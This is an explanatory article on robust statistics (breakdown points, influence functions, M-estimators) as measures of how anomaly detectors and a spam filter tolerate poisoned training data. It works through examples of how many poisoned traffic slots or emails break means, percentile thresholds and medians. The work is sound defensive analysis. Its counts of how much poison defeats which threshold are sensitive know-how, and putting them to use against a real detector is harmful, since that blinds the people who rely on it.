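# Breakdown point and influence functions as measures of tolerance to poisoned training data

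## Anomaly detectors, poisoned training traffic and the contamination model

The breakdown point and the influence function come from robust statistics, which studies how estimates behave when some of the data are wrong. The breakdown point is, roughly, the share of bad data at which an estimate becomes worthless. The influence function measures how a very small amount of bad data at one chosen point affects an estimate. Peter Huber, Frank Hampel and other statisticians developed the theory from the 1960s on, with copying errors and faulty measurements in mind. In the 2000s, security researchers applied it to data poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately sends traffic through a network so that the system guarding the network will learn from it.

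### How a detector learns, and from whom

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything too far from it. Much of its appeal is that it needs no examples of attacks, since new attacks may not resemble known ones. The detector estimates a centre (the typical volume) and a spread (how much volumes usually vary) from training data, such as a week of byte counts on each link of a network. With many links, it may instead estimate the main directions in which the volumes rise and fall together, as a detector based on principal component analysis does. A threshold sets how far a new measurement may lie from the centre or those directions before the detector flags it.

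The simplest anomaly detector treats points inside a ball as normal. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes one that takes the average x̄ of its training points and flags any new point x for which ‖x − x̄‖ > R, where R is a fixed radius. Choosing such a threshold is a compromise even when nobody is attacking the detector. Nelson and his colleagues had earlier built a detector for email viruses whose first stage learned from normal messages only. When set to catch nearly all the viruses, that stage wrongly flagged between 16.5% and 18.5% of the normal messages, so they had to add a second classifier after it.

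Normal traffic also changes over time, so a detector trained only once becomes outdated. Huang, Joseph and colleagues describe periodic retraining as typical of spam filtering, intrusion detection and virus detection in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). In their own work on a detector for a backbone network, they assumed that each week the detector discards the traffic it flagged during the past week and fits a new model to the rest, without anyone labeling the traffic by hand.

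Anyone who can send packets across the network can therefore add to the training set. Discarding flagged points gives limited protection, because the current model decides what to discard, and points just inside its threshold stay in. Against Nelson's ball, an attacker can place points near the edge, on the side where the planned attack lies. Retraining moves the average slightly in that direction and the edge moves with it, so the attacker can repeat the process from the new edge. Nelson admits that his group never considered that the training data might contain malicious points when designing the email detector, an oversight that led to his first project on adversarial learning.

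### Two goals for the attacker

Huang and colleagues classify attacks by the damage the attacker wants to do. In an integrity attack, he wants harmful activity to pass as normal. He poisons the training data so that a later attack, such as a flood of traffic that knocks a server offline, will fall inside the region the detector accepts. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this case on network traffic in *Antidote*. In an availability attack, he wants the detector to make so many mistakes, especially false alarms, that its owner can no longer use it.

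For a detector with a centre and a threshold, an attacker who wants to evade detection needs poison that widens the estimated spread or moves the centre towards the planned attack, while one who wants to cause false alarms needs poison that narrows the spread or moves the centre away from the honest traffic. An estimate can resist poison meant for one goal and still be vulnerable to poison meant for the other.

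The clearest figures for the second goal come from SpamBayes, a spam filter. It is not strictly an anomaly detector, because it learns from messages already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. Nelson sent it attack emails filled with dictionary words. The filter learned to treat ordinary words as a sign of spam, and 101 of these emails, about 1% of the training set, made it unusable. The spammer benefits indirectly, because the victim switches the filter off.

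### Four estimators and ten numbers

An estimator T is a rule that turns a distribution F into a number, T(F). A finite sample counts as a distribution that puts equal weight on each observed value, so the same rule applies to ten measurements and to an infinite population. With this definition, we can describe poisoning as an attacker changing F, and its effect as the resulting change in T(F).

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, uses data from a 1905 experiment on two sleeping drugs. The smallest of the ten values is 0.0 and the largest is 4.6, and between them lie 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 (twice), 1.4, 1.8 and 2.4. Textbooks had copied them for decades as an example of normally distributed data, although 4.6 is far from the others. The same values can also represent traffic volumes on a link.

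The mean is the sum divided by the number of values. The median is the middle value in order, or the midpoint of the two middle ones. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, with the average taken here by dividing by nine instead of ten, as is usual for samples. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the data from their median. Suppose a misplaced decimal point turns 4.6 into 46.

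| Quantity | With 4.6 | With 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.58 | 5.72 |
| Median | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Standard deviation | 1.23 | 14.17 |
| MAD | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Threshold: mean + 3 standard deviations | 5.27 | 48.2 |
| Threshold: median + 5 MADs | 3.30 | 3.30 |

One wrong value out of ten has raised the mean above every value in the original list. The threshold built on the mean and the standard deviation has risen from 5.27 to 48.2, so the wrong value, 46, now lies under it. In a sample of ten, no value can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is, because the standard deviation grows as fast as the value moves away. A three-standard-deviation rule trained on ten points can therefore never flag any of them. In this example, the median and the MAD do not change.

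### Why statisticians planned for the worst

Statisticians worried about contaminated data long before anyone poisoned a detector, because ordinary data sets contain errors too. Hampel collected estimates of the share of wrong values: about 10% "wild shots" in engineering data, 8–12% gross errors in a spot check of medical records at a clinic, and 5% certain plus another 2% suspected errors in routine seismogram readings. He concluded that 5–10% of values are usually wrong.

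Even much smaller amounts of contamination can make the mean inefficient. In 1960 John Tukey studied data that come mostly from a standard normal distribution but, with a small probability ε, from a normal distribution three times as wide. The resulting outliers are mild and hard to spot by eye. Hampel recounts that at ε = 0.1 the efficiency of the mean falls to about 70%, so it needs about ten observations to match the precision an efficient estimator gets from seven. Dropping the top and bottom 6% of the sample before taking the mean keeps efficiency above about 95% for every ε from 0 to 0.1.

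Contamination does more damage to measures of spread. On perfectly normal data, the mean deviation (the average absolute distance from the mean) is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation, and the statistician Ronald Fisher used this in 1920 to argue for the standard deviation. In Tukey's mixture, the mean deviation becomes the more efficient of the two once ε reaches 0.0018, or about one observation in 550. Stigler (2010) gives this threshold as 0.8%, but Hampel gives 0.18% as Huber's correction, and a calculation from the moments of the mixture agrees with Hampel. The standard deviation loses efficiency because its precision depends on fourth powers of the data, and an observation from the wide component adds, on average, 81 times as much to the fourth moment as an ordinary one.

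*John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) quotes Tukey's warning that the practical worry should be "barely detectable" departures from normality, since people will notice gross ones anyway. He warned that the effects of these small departures may be large. Tukey was writing about measurement error, but a careful attacker would also want poisoned data to be barely detectable.

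Tukey had worked with one particular kind of contamination. In 1964 Huber allowed all kinds at once. His gross-error model is the set of mixtures

(1 − ε)F + εG, where G is any distribution whatever.

F is the distribution of clean data, and ε is the contamination fraction. Each observation comes from F with probability 1 − ε and from G, which can be any distribution, with probability ε. With ε = 0.05, one measurement in twenty comes from G on average. G may produce a single extreme value, widely spread values, or a cluster just under a detector's threshold. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's paper the founding paper of the stability theory of statistical procedures because it gave the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to hold only approximately.

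Huber then treated estimation as a game in which the statistician picks an estimator and an opponent picks the G that makes its large-sample variance largest. The minimax estimator is the one whose worst-case variance is smallest. When F is normal, the worst mixture is normal in the middle and exponential in the tails, and the minimax estimator is the θ that solves Σψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0, where ψ(u) equals u when |u| ≤ k and stays at k or −k beyond that. An observation's influence is proportional to its distance from the estimate, up to a limit k that depends on ε. The estimator approaches the mean as k grows and the median as k shrinks.

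The opponent in this game was a mathematical convenience. Statisticians in 1964 had accidental errors in mind, such as misplaced decimal points. They did not know G and had no good way to learn it, so they looked for guarantees that hold for every G. Such guarantees also cover deliberate sabotage, which is why computer security researchers could use the theory without changing its mathematics.

Huber's contamination model does not fit poisoned traffic perfectly. Hampel mentions that the unknown part of the model was either arbitrary or, for mathematical convenience, symmetric. Symmetric contamination makes the estimated centre less precise but does not shift it in a particular direction, which is what an attacker nearly always wants to do. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, later extended the minimax approach to asymmetric contamination and accounted for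 bias as well as variance.

A harder problem is deciding how to measure contamination. The gross-error model suits an attacker who has complete control of a few data points, such as a spammer who writes whole emails. Huang and colleagues call this the insertion model. In their alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the points, but each only to a limited degree. The alteration model fits their network detector, where each data point is a time slice of traffic. Most of the traffic in a slice comes from other people, and the attacker can only add extra traffic, known as chaff. If he adds even a little chaff to every slice, 100% of the training points are contaminated. A statement such as "this detector tolerates 20% contamination" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies what the 20% is a fraction of.

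In his 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, Hampel split the general concern about stability into separate questions. One was whether a small change in the distribution always leads to a small change in the estimate. Another was how much contamination it takes to ruin the estimate completely, which gave the breakdown point. A third was how an infinitesimal amount of contamination at each possible location affects the estimate, which gave the influence function.

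### What it would mean to absorb bad traffic

A detector's owner wants to know how large a fraction of bad traffic the detector can absorb. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue dissertation, instead considers the expected minimum number of poisoned samples an attacker needs to succeed. Both measures depend a good deal on what "absorb" and "succeed" mean, as the ten numbers show.

The more careful of the two detectors sets its threshold at the median plus five MADs, so it accepts everything up to 3.3 and flags 4.6. Suppose an attacker adds four values of 2.4, a volume that already occurs in the honest data and is well under the threshold. The attacker then controls four of the fourteen points, or 29%. The median rises from 1.3 to 1.6 and the MAD from 0.4 to 0.8, so the threshold after retraining is 5.6 and the detector accepts 4.6, the value the attacker wanted to get through. By one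 reading the detector has still tolerated the poison, because neither estimate has diverged and the new median is a believable traffic volume.

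## The breakdown point

An estimate breaks down only when an attacker can push it as far as they like. Adding four values to those ten cannot do that to the median or the MAD, whatever the values are.

### Hampel's limit and Donoho and Huber's count

Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined the breakdown point for a sequence of estimators, as the sample grows without end. For Huber's gross-error model, the definition is

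ε*(T, F) = inf { ε : sup_G |T((1 − ε)F + εG) − T(F)| = ∞ }.

The inner part, sup_G, is the furthest the attacker can move the estimate by choosing the bad distribution G. The outer part, inf, is the smallest contamination fraction at which that distance becomes infinite. Below ε* the damage is bounded, though the bound may be very large.

The breakdown point grew out of Hampel's work on the influence function, which approximates an estimator by a straight line near the clean distribution F. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalls that he wanted to know how far from F this approximation could still be useful. The simplest answer he could think of was the distance to the nearest point where the estimate becomes infinite. He credits J. L. Hodges, who in 1967 had studied how many extreme values an estimator could tolerate.

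Hampel's original definition uses the Prohorov distance rather than mixtures. A distribution is within ε of F in this distance if one can produce it from F by moving a share ε of the data anywhere and the rest by no more than ε. The definition therefore covers small errors in every value, such as rounding, as well as gross errors in a few. Hampel considers the gross-error model too narrow in theory but thinks it captures the most important deviations, and most later work uses that model or something close to it.

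A detector trains on a finite number of measurements, so a useful measure of tolerance should show how many of them can be poisoned before it fails. In 1983 David Donoho and Huber defined two versions of the breakdown point for finite samples. Let X be a sample of n clean values.

- Replacement: the attacker overwrites k of the n values. The breakdown point is k/n for the smallest k that lets him move the estimate without limit.
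- Addition: the attacker leaves the honest values alone and adds k of his own. The breakdown point is k/(n + k) for the smallest such k.

Replacement suits a monitor that records the traffic on one link every five minutes, because a week always has 2,016 measurements and the attacker can only change the values of some of them. Addition suits a spam filter, where attack emails join the messages already in the training set. Nelson's 101 attack emails joined 10,000 such messages, so the contamination fraction was 101/10,101.

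To break the median of the traffic week, an attacker must replace 1,008 measurements or add 2,016. The corresponding fractions, 1,008/2,016 and 2,016/4,032, are both exactly one half. Serfling (2009), in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points*, explains that replacing k of n values is the same as deleting k honest values and then adding k bad ones to the remaining n − k. He proves that if either the addition or the replacement breakdown point approaches a limit as the sample grows, the other approaches the same limit. He writes that this result "grants a pardon" to authors who have compared one estimator's addition figure with another's replacement figure.

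Sources also define the breakdown point in two slightly different ways. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, define it as the smallest share of bad data that breaks the estimate, which gives the mean a breakdown point of 1/n. Others, including Loh (2023) in *Robust statistics*, define it as the largest share the estimate can tolerate, which gives the mean a breakdown point of 0. In the replacement version, the two definitions always differ by one data point for a given sample. For example, the median of the traffic week tolerates 1,007 bad measurements and breaks with 1,008.

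### The mean, the trimmed mean and the median

Changing one of the 2,016 measurements by an amount Δ changes the mean by Δ/2,016. The definition doesn't limit Δ, so a single bad measurement can move the mean to any value. The same thing happens in the gross-error model. If F has mean μ and the attacker puts all the contamination at a point x, the mean of the mixture is (1 − ε)μ + εx, which grows without limit as x grows, for any ε above zero. The mean therefore has ε* = 0.

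A trimmed mean drops a fixed share α of the sorted values from each end and averages the rest. With α = 5%, it drops the 100 largest and 100 smallest of the 2,016 measurements. An attacker who makes 100 measurements enormous has little effect, because the rule discards all of them. If the attacker makes 101 enormous, one stays in the average and can move it arbitrarily far. The trimmed mean breaks once the number of bad values exceeds the number dropped from one end, so ε* = α.

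The median of the traffic week lies midway between the 1,008th and 1,009th values in ascending order. If the attacker makes 1,007 measurements enormous, 1,009 honest ones remain below them, so both middle values are honest. He can raise the median, but not above the highest honest value. With one more bad measurement, he controls the 1,009th value, and the median rises with it.

Huber's minimax estimator has the same breakdown point as the median, even though it behaves more like the mean on clean data. The estimator chooses θ so that the sum Σψ(xᵢ − θ) is zero. Suppose an attacker controls m of the n values and tries to drag θ far above all the honest ones. Each honest value then contributes −k to the sum and each bad value contributes at most +k, so the sum can reach zero only if m is at least half of n. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that the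 breakdown point is one half for every such estimator whose ψ is bounded, never decreases, and treats positive and negative errors alike.

Some robust estimators have a breakdown point below one half. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator takes the median of the averages of all pairs of measurements. If a fraction ε of the measurements is corrupted, both members of a pair are uncorrupted in a share (1 − ε)² of the pairs. The estimator breaks when that share falls below one half, at ε = 1 − √½, or about 29%. In the traffic week, that is roughly 590 bad measurements.

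### Two ways for a spread estimate to fail

A measure of spread can fail by growing without limit or by shrinking to zero. Both failures matter to a detector whose threshold is a centre plus some multiple of the spread. If the spread grows without limit, so does the threshold, and the detector accepts everything. If the spread shrinks to zero, the threshold falls to the centre and the detector flags about half of the legitimate traffic.

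The definition as written only covers growth in the spread, because a spread that falls from 1 to 0 has moved by just 1. Statisticians usually apply the definition to the logarithm of the spread instead, as *Breakdown and Groups* and *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* do. The logarithm goes to plus infinity when the spread grows without bound and to minus infinity when it shrinks to zero, so both count as breakdown.

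One bad measurement at a distance x from the rest adds roughly x²/2,016 to the variance, so an attacker can make the standard deviation arbitrarily large by replacing a single measurement. To bring it to zero, the attacker would have to make all the measurements equal, which means replacing 2,015 of them. The breakdown point is based on the smaller of these two counts, so it is 1 in 2,016.

An attacker must corrupt about half the data to make the MAD either arbitrarily large or zero. To make it arbitrarily large, he changes 1,008 measurements, exactly half, to enormous values. The median then lies halfway between the honest measurements and his own, far from both, so the MAD is enormous too. If he changes only 1,007, the median stays among the honest values and more than half of the distances from it stay modest, so the MAD does too.

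To make the MAD collapse to zero, the attacker needs more than half of the measurements to be equal. The median then equals that common value, so more than half of the distances from the median are zero. If the honest measurements are all different, he can replace 1,008 of them with copies of another, which gives 1,009 equal values, just over half.

Real traffic may already contain many identical values, which makes the attacker's task easier. Suppose the link is idle in 605 of the 2,016 slots, about 30%. Those slots are already zero, so 404 more zeros, about 20% of the week, would reduce the MAD to zero. Davies and Gather show that, in general, the breakdown point of the MAD is one half minus the share of the most common value, or zero if that value makes up more than half of the data. They also propose a modified MAD that uses more than half of the distances when there are ties. On the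 link with 30% idle slots, it would break down at 35%, which they show is the best possible.

According to *Some notes on location and scatter functionals* (2005), the MAD keeps its breakdown point of one half even with ties if one accepts zero as a valid spread, which a detector's owner could hardly do. But an attacker who can only add traffic cannot make a busy slot idle. To collapse the MAD to zero, he would have to add traffic to quieter slots until more than half the slots in the week had the same, higher volume.

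### Why no location estimate can exceed one half

An estimate of a centre is translation-equivariant if adding θ to every measurement adds θ to the estimate, so that T(X + θ) = T(X) + θ. The mean, the trimmed mean and the median all have this property. It is a natural requirement, and it limits the breakdown point to at most one half. The following proof is from the MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), with the traffic week in place of a general sample.

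1. Suppose a translation-equivariant estimate T could withstand 1,008 bad measurements out of 2,016. Then there is some positive number M such that T stays between −M and M for every week that differs from the honest week X in at most 1,008 slots.
2. Add 3M to every measurement in X to get a second week, X + 3M. By equivariance, T stays between 2M and 4M for every week that differs from X + 3M in at most 1,008 slots.
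3. Build a week W that takes its first 1,008 slots from X and the other 1,008 from X + 3M.
4. W differs from X in 1,008 slots, so T(W) is at most M. It also differs from X + 3M in 1,008 slots, so T(W) is at least 2M. No number satisfies both conditions, so T cannot exist.

In week W, half of the data look like honest traffic and the other half look like the same traffic at a higher level. An analyst cannot tell from the data which half the attacker wrote. An estimate that is not equivariant can exceed the bound. For example, a rule that always returns zero never breaks down, but only because it ignores the data.

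Davies and Gather illustrate the bound with six values: 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, and the same three with a large number λ added to each. The median is 1.55 + λ/2, which grows without limit as λ does. They then change 1.5 + λ to 1.51 + λ. The upper three values are no longer an exact copy of the lower three, so the proof does not apply, and they point out that one can define translation-equivariant estimates that do not break down at this sample. They conclude that the connection between equivariance and breakdown is more fragile than people suppose. Hampel replied that they had forgotten the small print. His original definition also counts small movements of the data as contamination, and he guessed that under it such an estimate would have a breakdown point of about 0.005. He does not explain the figure, but moving 1.5 and 1.51 + λ by 0.005 each restores the exact copy.

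One half is also harder to reach when a detector estimates the centre of many links at once. Statisticians often ask that such an estimate follow every rescaling and rotation of the axes as well as every shift. Hampel recounts that Ricardo Maronna showed in 1976 that well-behaved estimates of this kind have a breakdown point of at most about one divided by the number of dimensions. For 50 links that would be 2%. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-posteriors*, likewise note that a bounded ψ guarantees one half for a single quantity but not in general for several. Other estimates do reach 50% in many dimensions, though Hampel calls them "pathological" and would rather give up exact equivariance. Gross errors, he argues, often hit single coordinates, so they do not respect rotations anyway. (For a principal direction, which cannot run off to infinity, breakdown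 needs a different definition.)

### The threshold is an estimate too

A detector that uses the median as its centre and the MAD as its spread can still fail below 50% contamination, depending on how its owner sets the threshold. One simple method is to score each training measurement, for example by its distance from the median in MADs, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. This is appealing because the owner chooses the false alarm rate directly. About 1% of ordinary traffic will exceed the threshold.

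With 2,016 training scores, the 99th percentile is the 1,996th in ascending order, which leaves 20 above it. An attacker who makes 20 measurements enormous fills those 20 places and can raise the threshold no further than the highest legitimate score. If he makes 21 enormous, the 1,996th score is one of his, and he can set the threshold as high as he wants. The detector will then accept any volume below that threshold, even though the centre and the spread have hardly moved.

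The MIT notes prove that the j-th smallest of n values tolerates min(j − 1, n − j) bad ones, so the median tolerates the most and the minimum and maximum tolerate the fewest. A threshold at a high percentile q has a breakdown point of about 1 − q, which is also the false alarm rate that the owner chose, so choosing a lower false alarm rate reduces the tolerance to bad data. At the 99.9th percentile, three bad measurements are enough to cause breakdown, and one is enough if the owner sets the threshold at the highest score seen in training.

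| Estimate from 2,016 measurements | Replacements needed to break it | Share | Additions needed to break it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.05% | 1 | 0.05% |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.05% | 1 | 0.05% |
| 99th-percentile threshold | 21 | 1.04% | 21 | 1.03% |
| 5% trimmed mean | 101 | 5.01% | 107 | 5.04% |
| Median | 1,008 | 50% | 2,016 | 50% |
| MAD (no tied values) | 1,008 | 50% | 2,015 | 49.99% |

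The attacker needs to control the link's traffic for five minutes of the week to break the mean, an hour and three quarters to break the percentile threshold, and three and a half days to break the median. A detector that combines a robust centre with a percentile threshold is no more resistant than the threshold.

The owner can avoid this by setting the threshold at the median plus five MADs, as in the ten-number example. This threshold becomes infinite only if the median or the MAD does, so it keeps their breakdown point of one half. However, the false alarm rate now depends on the shape of the traffic distribution. On a link with frequent legitimate bursts, the threshold may flag far more than 1% of the slots. To find a better multiple, the owner would need to look at the upper tail of the training data, where a few bad measurements do the most damage.

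### Unlimited values and traffic volume

These counts assume that a bad measurement can be as large as the attacker likes, but a real link limits its size. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second can move at most 375 gigabytes in five minutes. Suppose the honest slots average 10 gigabytes. An attacker who saturates the link for one slot adds 365 gigabytes to the weekly total and raises the mean by 0.18 gigabytes, or 1.8%. By the definition, one bad measurement breaks the mean, but an attacker would need 56 saturated slots to double it here. A detector that discards flagged traffic before retraining might also discard those slots.

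Davies and Gather defend the use of infinity because it is simpler. If the definition used some large number instead, every result would depend on which number. They compare it to a derivative, which describes an infinitely small step but is useful because real small steps behave similarly. By the same reasoning, the breakdown point misleads when the values an attacker can produce are too small for the limit to describe their effect. The median still resists a few saturated slots far better than the mean, but the figure of one bad measurement in 2,016 greatly overstates how easily this attacker can ruin the mean.

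The breakdown point is also a share of data points, whereas the resource an attacker uses to send chaff is traffic. Suppose he adds 0.2 gigabytes to every slot of the week. This takes 403 gigabytes, or 2% of the honest volume, and raises the mean by 0.2 gigabytes. Putting all 403 gigabytes into two slots would raise the mean by the same amount, because the mean depends only on the total. The median would barely change with two bad slots, but it rises by exactly 0.2 gigabytes when he spreads the chaff evenly, because it is translation equivariant and so follows any shift common to all the data.

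A breakdown point of 50% offers no guarantee against evenly spread chaff, because the chaff touches every slot, even though the attack requires few resources and no single slot looks unusual. When Nelson tested poisoning on a network-traffic detector, he measured each attack's strength by the relative volume of chaff rather than the number of slots it touched.

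## The influence function and gross-error sensitivity

An attacker who controls 1% of the training data cannot break a median, but he can move it a little. The influence function measures how far it moves, depending on where he puts the data. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics, Part 1*, borrows an analogy from Galileo, in which the influence function describes how a beam bends in proportion to a light weight, and the breakdown point is the weight that snaps it.

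### The effect of one point

Hampel's definition starts from the gross-error model but puts all the bad data at a single value x:

IF(x; T, F) = lim_{ε→0} [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

As before, F is the clean distribution and T the estimator. δₓ is a distribution with all its weight at x, so the mixture is clean data with a fraction ε moved to x. The numerator is the resulting change in the estimate. Dividing by ε gives the change per unit of contamination, and the limit takes ε to zero. If the influence at x is 3 gigabytes, moving 1% of the data to x shifts the estimate by about 0.03 gigabytes. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats the influence function as essentially the first derivative of an estimator.

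An attacker might prefer to spread his data over many values. For small ε, as Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, explains, the effect is then roughly ε times the average influence over those values. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so spreading the data out never beats putting it all at the worst point. The influence at that point is the gross-error sensitivity:

γ*(T, F) = sup_x |IF(x; T, F)|

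An attacker who controls a small fraction ε of the training data can shift the estimate by about εγ*, although this approximation requires some extra conditions and becomes less accurate as ε grows. Statisticians call an estimator B-robust if γ* is finite, a term that *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) also uses.

### The mean and the median

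The contaminated mean is again (1 − ε)μ + εx. Subtracting the clean mean μ leaves ε(x − μ), and dividing by ε gives

IF(x; mean, F) = x − μ.

A point's influence on the mean grows in proportion to its distance from μ and has no upper limit, so the gross-error sensitivity γ* is infinite. An attacker can therefore raise the mean most by submitting the largest values that the link and the detector's filtering allow.

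For the median, suppose F has a density f and a median m, and the attacker puts his data at some x above m. The new median m′ has half the contaminated distribution below it. All of that half is clean data, so (1 − ε)F(m′) = ½, which for small ε means that F(m′) is about ½ + ε/2. Near m, the function F rises at the rate f(m), so the median has to move up by about ε/(2f(m)) to cover the extra ε/2. Data placed below m has the opposite effect, and therefore

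IF(x; median, F) = 1/(2f(m)) for x > m, and −1/(2f(m)) for x < m.

The median's influence function depends on whether x is above or below the median, but not on how far away it is. A value barely above the median raises it as much as a value a thousand times larger. For normal data with standard deviation σ, the density at the median, f(m), is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the gross-error sensitivity γ* is σ√(π/2), or about 1.253σ.

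The median is more sensitive than the mean to points near the centre. A point less than 1.253σ from the centre moves the median more than the mean, and about 79% of normally distributed data lie that close.

The median's gross-error sensitivity, γ*, also depends on the density at the median. Suppose half the measurements on a link come from quiet hours and half from busy hours. The two halves are normally distributed with means of 7 and 13 gigabytes, and each has a standard deviation of 1.5. The median is 10, but few measurements are near it, and γ* is 13.9 gigabytes. For a single normal distribution with the same overall spread, γ* would be 4.2, although the median's breakdown point is one half in both cases.

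### Measures of spread

Moving a fraction ε of the data to x changes the variance from σ² to (1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)(x − μ)². The influence function of the variance is therefore (x − μ)² − σ², and the chain rule gives the one for the standard deviation:

IF(x; standard deviation, F) = [(x − μ)² − σ²] / (2σ).

A point 10σ from the mean has an influence of 49.5σ on the standard deviation, compared with 10σ on the mean. Points within one standard deviation of the mean have a negative influence because they make the data more concentrated. This influence is never lower than −σ/2, so an attacker can raise the estimate of the standard deviation far more than they can lower it.

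The MAD of normal data is 0.6745σ, so statisticians usually multiply it by 1.4826 to estimate σ. Half the clean data lie within one MAD of the median. If the attacker puts his data further out than that, the MAD has to grow until it covers an extra ε/2 of the clean data, just as the median had to move. His data then have an influence of 1.167σ on the rescaled MAD, or −1.167σ if he places them closer in. Both effects are bounded, and an attacker who wants a wider threshold need only place his data slightly more than 0.6745σ from the centre.

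A small γ* does not imply a high breakdown point. When rescaled to estimate σ, the interquartile range (the distance between the quarter and three-quarter points of the sorted data) has the same influence function for normal data as the rescaled MAD. Yet Rousseeuw lists breakdown points of 25% for the interquartile range and 50% for the MAD. He also lists a 50% breakdown point for the Qₙ estimator, which is based on the distances between pairs of data points. Qₙ has a higher γ* than the MAD, at 2.07σ, but it is more efficient on normal data, at 82% compared with 37%.

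Influence functions add like derivatives, so a threshold's influence function can be calculated from those of its parts. For a threshold at the median plus five MADs, without the rescaling factor, a point more than 0.67σ above the centre of normal data has an influence of 1.253σ through the median and 5 × 0.787σ through the MAD, or 5.2σ in total. For a threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations, a point at the threshold has an influence of 3σ + 3 × 4σ = 15σ. An attacker who puts 1% of the data at that point raises the mean-based threshold by about 0.15σ and the median-based one by about 0.05σ. For points less than about 1.8σ above the centre, the median-based threshold is more sensitive.

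### The sensitivity curve

In practice, a detector's owner has a finite sample rather than a distribution F. The sensitivity curve is the finite-sample version of the influence function. It takes a sample of n values, adds one more at x, and multiplies the change in the estimate by the new sample size:

SC(x) = (n + 1) · [T(x₁, …, xₙ, x) − T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

The extra point makes up a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the data, so multiplying the change in the estimate by n + 1 gives the change per unit of contamination. Under suitable conditions, the curve approaches the influence function as the sample grows.

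Suppose an attacker adds an eleventh measurement to Hampel's ten values, read once more as traffic volumes on a link.

| Added value | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | −0.28 | 0 | −0.66 | −1.1 |
| 2.4 | 0.82 | 0 | −0.41 | 1.1 |
| 4.6 | 3.02 | 0 | 2.75 | 1.1 |
| 46 | 44.42 | 0 | 134.35 | 1.1 |

The mean's column is exactly x − 1.58, the distance from the original mean, as the influence function predicts. The MAD's column stops growing at 1.1, because any value far enough from the median raises the MAD from 0.4 to 0.5. The median has zeros only because this sample has two values of 1.3 in the middle, so one extra measurement on either side cannot shift the median. In Rousseeuw's example of nine log incomes, which has no ties, the median's sensitivity curve runs from −0.20 to 0.15.

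A robust threshold can be easier to move than a mean-based one, as the row for 2.4 shows. Adding that single value raises the median plus five MADs from 3.3 to 3.8, while the mean plus three standard deviations falls slightly, from 5.27 to 5.23. Adding 46 instead would also raise the robust threshold to 3.8, but it would raise the mean-based threshold to 45.95.

### Clipping the score function

Huber's minimax estimator belongs to a family called M-estimators, which all solve Σψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0 but differ in the choice of ψ, the score function. The choice ψ(u) = u gives the mean, and using only the sign of u gives the median. One formula covers the influence function of them all. To derive it, write θ(ε) for the estimate under contamination, which satisfies

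(1 − ε) E[ψ(X − θ(ε))] + ε ψ(x − θ(ε)) = 0,

where E is the average over clean data. Differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The term E[ψ(X − θ)] is zero on clean data, so it drops out, and what remains is

IF(x; T, F) = ψ(x − θ) / E[ψ′(X − θ)].

The denominator is a constant, so the influence function is the score function ψ rescaled. If ψ is bounded, so is the influence. Marusic and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of Bayesian methods, whose output is a distribution of plausible values rather than one number.

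Huber's ψ has a slope of 1 inside its limit k and 0 outside, so the denominator of the influence function is the share of clean data within k of the centre. With k = 1.345σ and normal data, that share is 82%, and the largest influence is 1.345σ/0.82, or 1.64σ. An attacker can't increase a point's influence by moving it further out than 1.345σ. Clipping also makes the estimate more sensitive than the mean to points within that limit, since their influence is (x − θ)/0.82 instead of x − θ.

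The limit k has to be proportional to the spread of the data, so the owner must estimate the spread first. If he used the standard deviation, one very large measurement could raise the limit enough to undo the clipping. Rousseeuw recommends a spread estimate with a high breakdown point, such as Qₙ.

A trimmed mean has the same influence function as one of Huber's estimators. Although it discards extreme values, distant points still have some influence, because each value added above the centre pushes a lower one into the part that remains. On normal data, trimming 9% from each end gives the same influence function as k = 1.345σ. Rousseeuw pairs 25% trimming with a k of 1.349, but that number is the largest influence; the matching k is 0.674. The trimmed mean has a breakdown point of 9% and Huber's estimator has one of 50%, a difference that the influence function does not show, as with the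 interquartile range and the MAD.

### Redescending estimators

With Huber's estimator, a measurement a million times too large still has as much influence as one at 1.345σ. A redescending estimator uses a ψ that rises, falls again and reaches zero at some distance c. Tukey's bisquare function is a common choice:

ψ(u) = u(1 − u²/c²)² for |u| ≤ c, and 0 beyond c.

One can think of any M-estimator of location as a weighted mean in which a point at distance u from the estimate has weight ψ(u)/u. The mean gives every point the same weight. Huber's weights fall off as k/|u| once |u| exceeds k, whereas the bisquare weights reach zero at a finite distance.

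In Rousseeuw's income data, nine of the ten values lie between 9.52 and 10.47, and the tenth is 15.21. Including the tenth moves the mean from 9.97 to 10.49 and Huber's estimate from 9.97 to 10.00. The bisquare estimate is 9.96 with or without it.

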